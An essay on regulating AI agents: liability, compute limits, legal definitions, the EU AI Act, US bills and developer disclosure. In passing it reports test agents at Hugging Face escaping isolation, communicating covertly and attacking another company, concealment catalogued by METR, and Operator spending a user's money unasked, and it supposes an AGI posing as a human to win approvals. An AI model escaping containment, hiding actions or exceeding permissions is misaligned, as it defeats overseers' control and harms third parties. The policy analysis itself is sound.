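This could favour tools. Suppose a firm's highly capable agent makes an error in 1% of jobs, and each error costs a stranger $1,000. Victims can prove carelessness in a fifth of cases. The firm could instead use a tool with the same error rate and pay an employee $5 a job to check its advice and carry it out. The employee catches 80% of the errors.

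| | Agent | Tool and employee |
|---|---|---|
| Average damage per job | $10 | $2 |
| Firm's cost if both face fault-based liability | $2 | $5.40 |
| Firm's cost if only the agent faces strict liability | $10 | $5.40 |

Under fault-based liability, the firm saves money by choosing the agent, although the agent does five times as much damage. Under strict liability, the firm saves money by choosing the tool. However, the passive safe harbour requires a system to have very little ability to act "even under modest modification", and a capable language model would probably fail that test.

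Liability also works poorly against catastrophes, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. Aguirre agrees that liability is the wrong way to prevent large-scale risks and wants regulation to take over. In the meantime, courts could order a company to stop dangerous work.

### Limits on computing power

The computing limits are meant to prevent superintelligence. Aguirre would limit training to 10²⁷ operations (single additions or multiplications) and a running system to 10²⁰ operations a second. As of March 2025, no existing model had reached the training limit. Developers would have to report models that exceed 10²⁵ operations in training or 10¹⁸ a second in use.

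Governments could enforce the limits through the few companies that design and make advanced AI chips. The chips could confirm their location and stop working unless a regulator kept renewing their permission. A developer might try to evade the training limit by training a small model on a large model's output, so Aguirre would count the computation behind both models.

These limits apply equally to an adviser and an agent, and they still allow very powerful systems. Aguirre estimates that a model like GPT-4 needs 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ operations a second to match the speed of human thought. The speed limit is 10,000 to 100,000 times higher. Aguirre accepts that limits on computing are unlikely to prevent a dangerous AGI unless they are quite low, so the plan also needs the tiers.

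Better algorithms would weaken the limits too. In image recognition, the computation needed for a given level of performance has fallen about 2.5-fold a year. If the same were true of the most capable models, performance that once took 10²⁷ operations would take about 10²⁵ five years later, so the authority would have to keep lowering the limit.

### A future built on tools

Aguirre thinks people could get nearly everything they want from AI without AGI. *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human*, explains what would make such AI controllable. People would make the important decisions, and where a system acted alone, its developer would have to state the probability that it would exceed its limits and justify that figure. The chapter compares AI tools to a chainsaw and AGI to a pet tiger. A chainsaw can still hurt people, and Aguirre expects AI tools to cause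 job losses and help people run scams and manipulate others.

In 2025, the Foresight Institute published a scenario called the Tool AI pathway, in which powerful but controllable systems with limited agency provide many of the benefits people expect from AGI. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote it after consulting 13 people, including Aguirre. They present it as a plausible future rather than a recommendation.

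The institute asked Aguirre to test the scenario against several difficulties, including incentives, liability and whether it could happen. Erkers discussed another difficulty, the trade-off between safety and speed, in the Future of Life Institute's *How We Keep Humans in Control of AI* (2025). Aguirre concedes that some cures would take longer without AGI and calls this "a real cost". Companies and countries would also have to resist the commercial pull towards agents for as long as the restrictions lasted.

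It is unclear how long a restriction on AGI would last. Aguirre leaves open the possibility of building AGI later if there are strong safety guarantees and a global discussion. A temporary restriction may be easier to agree on than a permanent one, but rival companies could easily disagree about when the guarantees were strong enough.

### How official definitions go wrong

A law that treats agents differently has to define them. *Mind The Gap*, published in March 2026, compares 11 descriptions of agentic AI from public bodies, legal scholars and a bank, and finds no widely adopted legal definition. It identifies four recurring errors:

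- **Describing software as a mind.** New Zealand's guidance credits agents with "designing" their own workflow. The paper argues that such language draws regulators' attention to the machine's supposed judgement and away from the permissions its developer chose.
- **Counting agents.** The European Data Protection Supervisor reserves the term "agentic AI" for systems that coordinate several agents. A single agent with access to a company's database would not qualify.
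- **Treating autonomy as a scale.** The EU's AI Act and a US government framework both refer to "varying levels of autonomy". The paper argues that putting a model in a loop with tools changes the structure of the system.
- **Mistaking stored text for learning.** Guidance from New South Wales describes agents that improve through memory. In most agents, the model's parameters stay fixed while the software adds old text to the prompt.

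The point about learning matters because a law might require a company to recertify a system that had not changed. But stored text can change what an agent does even when the model stays the same, as happened when the Hugging Face agents passed notes to one another.

The objection to a scale is less convincing, because two agents can use the same loop while one asks permission for every command and the other works unattended all night. *Mind The Gap*'s own definition requires "minimal human intervention", which is also a matter of degree.

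The paper's advice to regulate permissions also relies on the assumption that an agent's prompt, tools and surrounding code strictly limit its behaviour, which is true only if those limits work as intended. At Hugging Face, agents that OpenAI meant to isolate found ways to communicate and attack another company. An inspector who had read only the intended permissions would have missed this.

### The EU's AI Act and the proposals in Congress

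The EU's AI Act has no separate category for agents. It regulates many systems by their use and counts AI that screens job applicants as high-risk, so the hiring program from the first section would face stricter rules than many agents with far more freedom to act. The Act also imposes duties on the makers of general-purpose models. These duties are heavier for models that pose a systemic risk, which the Act presumes of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

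*Mind The Gap* describes two problems with applying the Act to agents. The first is that the Act relies on a system's intended purpose and foreseeable misuse, but a developer cannot predict every step an agent will take. A developer can still foresee some kinds of harm. Anyone who gives an agent permission to delete files can foresee that it might delete the wrong ones.

The second problem concerns responsibility. The Act distinguishes the "provider", which develops a system, from the "deployer", which uses it. Suppose a business downloads a free model, puts it in a loop and lets it edit a customer database. *Mind The Gap* argues that the business has created the agency, but that the Act leaves unclear who is liable for what follows. Article 25 partly addresses this by making a deployer the provider if it changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk, or substantially modifies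 one that is already high-risk. But a business that adds a loop for routine office work might do neither.

Three proposals on advanced AI were before the US Congress in early December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, so it would regulate models mainly by capability. The FRONTIER Act also concerns the most advanced AI but sets no binding federal safety standards. The draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, a rule better suited to agents. A court could apply that rule without deciding whether the model was a tool or an agent.

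### Who should answer for an agent?

ARI's *The Stick, the Carrot and the Net* (2025) illustrates the need for rules with the case of Operator, an early OpenAI agent that reportedly spent a user's money without permission. Responsibility is fairly easy to trace in that case because OpenAI made both the model and the agent. But Staufer and colleagues found that most agent companies rely on a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

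HubSpot's Breeze agents are an example. OpenAI supplies the models, HubSpot provides the platform, and a business creates its own agent by filling in templates. Actions require approval by default, but the business can let an agent run unattended whenever a certain event occurs. HubSpot cannot foresee every way businesses will use its platform, and a business cannot inspect the model.

| Who could the law regulate? | What do they control? | What is the difficulty? |
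|---|---|---|
| The model's maker | Training and built-in refusals | It may not know which tools others connect to the model |
| The agent's builder | The loop, the available tools and the default approvals | Building an agent takes little code, so there may be too many builders to inspect |
| The user | The task, the data and the final permissions | Users may be unable to judge how the model will behave |

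Regulators could inspect model makers most easily, because there are few of them and a correction to one model reaches every agent that uses it. But a maker that has published its model for anyone to download cannot withdraw it or see what people build with it. Builders are the most directly involved in turning a model from a tool into an agent, and users are often the only ones who know how serious a mistake would be.

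The joint and several liability that Aguirre proposes would let an injured person claim compensation without first working out which company was at fault. The model maker might often pay, since it is likely to have the most money, so it would have a reason to restrict what customers could connect to its model. That would help keep tools from becoming agents, but it would also give a few large companies more power over everyone else's products. Aguirre also argues for limits on access and for guardrails outside the AI itself in the Future of Life Institute's *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements* (May 2026).

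Legal scholars disagree about how far existing law can help. Kolt (2026) draws on the law of agency, which covers people who act on behalf of others, such as a broker who sells shares for a client. The broker may know more than the client, has to use discretion and may be disloyal. Clients manage these problems with incentives, monitoring and legal penalties. Kolt argues that these may not work on AI agents, whose decisions are hard to interpret and which operate at unprecedented speed and scale. A review of Kolt's work in Jotwell, an online law journal, adds that the difference between a tool and an actor may be small, so lawyers would have to define it carefully.

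Desai (2026) is more optimistic and argues that existing governance can cope if developers keep improving alignment. Desai also wants AI agents to explain themselves well enough for users to prevent or correct mistakes. This would help with ordinary errors, but a user who relied on an agent's explanations could miss deliberate concealment like that in METR's catalogue of incidents.

### What developers disclose

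Officials need to know how agents behave, no matter whom the law regulates. The latest edition of the AI Agent Index, which covers 30 products as of 31 December 2025, shows that developers publish little about this.

| What was publicly available? | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A reference to an AI safety framework | 15 |
| Results on tests of capability | 9 |
| Results of internal safety tests | 5 |
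| A detailed safety report on the agent, not just its model | 4 |
| Evidence of testing by a third party | 3 |

A test of the model alone can miss dangers that come from an agent's tools, memory and permissions. According to the AI Agent Index website, 13 of the 30 agents had the highest levels of autonomy, and only ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use disclosed any safety tests of agentic behaviour. These four were also the only agents with their own safety reports.

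The figures do not show how much testing companies did in private, because Staufer and colleagues used public information and only 23% of the companies responded when invited to correct it. The first edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), found a published safety policy for 13 of 67 systems, but it included many academic projects and used different criteria, so comparing the two editions cannot show whether disclosure is improving.

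### Agency, capability or use?

Rules can apply to systems that act by themselves, to systems above some level of ability, or to particular uses. Each approach misses some of the dangers described in earlier sections.

| Case | Rule based on agency | Rule based on capability | Rule based on use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hiring program ranks people unfairly | Misses it | Misses it | Covers it |
| Someone designs a pathogen with a specialised tool | Misses it | May miss it if the tool needed little computation | Covers it if the law restricts such tools |
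| A cheap agent deletes a company's records | Covers it | Misses it | May miss it if the work is routine |
| An unreleased agent escapes from a test | Covers it if the rule applies before release | Covers it if the model is above the threshold | Probably misses it |
| A customer turns a powerful chatbot into an agent | Covers it, if anyone notices | Covers the model from the start | Depends on the task |

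Aguirre's tiers combine agency with capability, but the pathogen example shows that use matters too. An expert virology program could be narrow and passive, which would put it in tier 1, though Aguirre suggests in a note that it should probably go in a higher tier.

Rules based on agency are easiest to apply where agents interact with outside systems. A law could require every agent to identify itself to the websites it uses. ChatGPT Agent was the only product in the index that signed its requests cryptographically, which lets a website check where they came from. Six of the 30 agents presented themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers. If the law required signatures, a bank could refuse payments from unsigned agents without knowing anything about their goals or intelligence.

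Lawmakers could also require human approval for irreversible actions and a reliable way to stop an agent. Four agents in the index could act autonomously but had no documented way to be stopped. These rules would reduce everyday harm even if agentic AGI never arrived.

They would be much weaker against agentic AGI, which might imitate a human user or persuade someone to approve its actions. They could also come too late. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested, and most were copies of a model that OpenAI had not released. A rule has to apply during development to cover a case like that, before anyone has sold the system as a tool or an agent.
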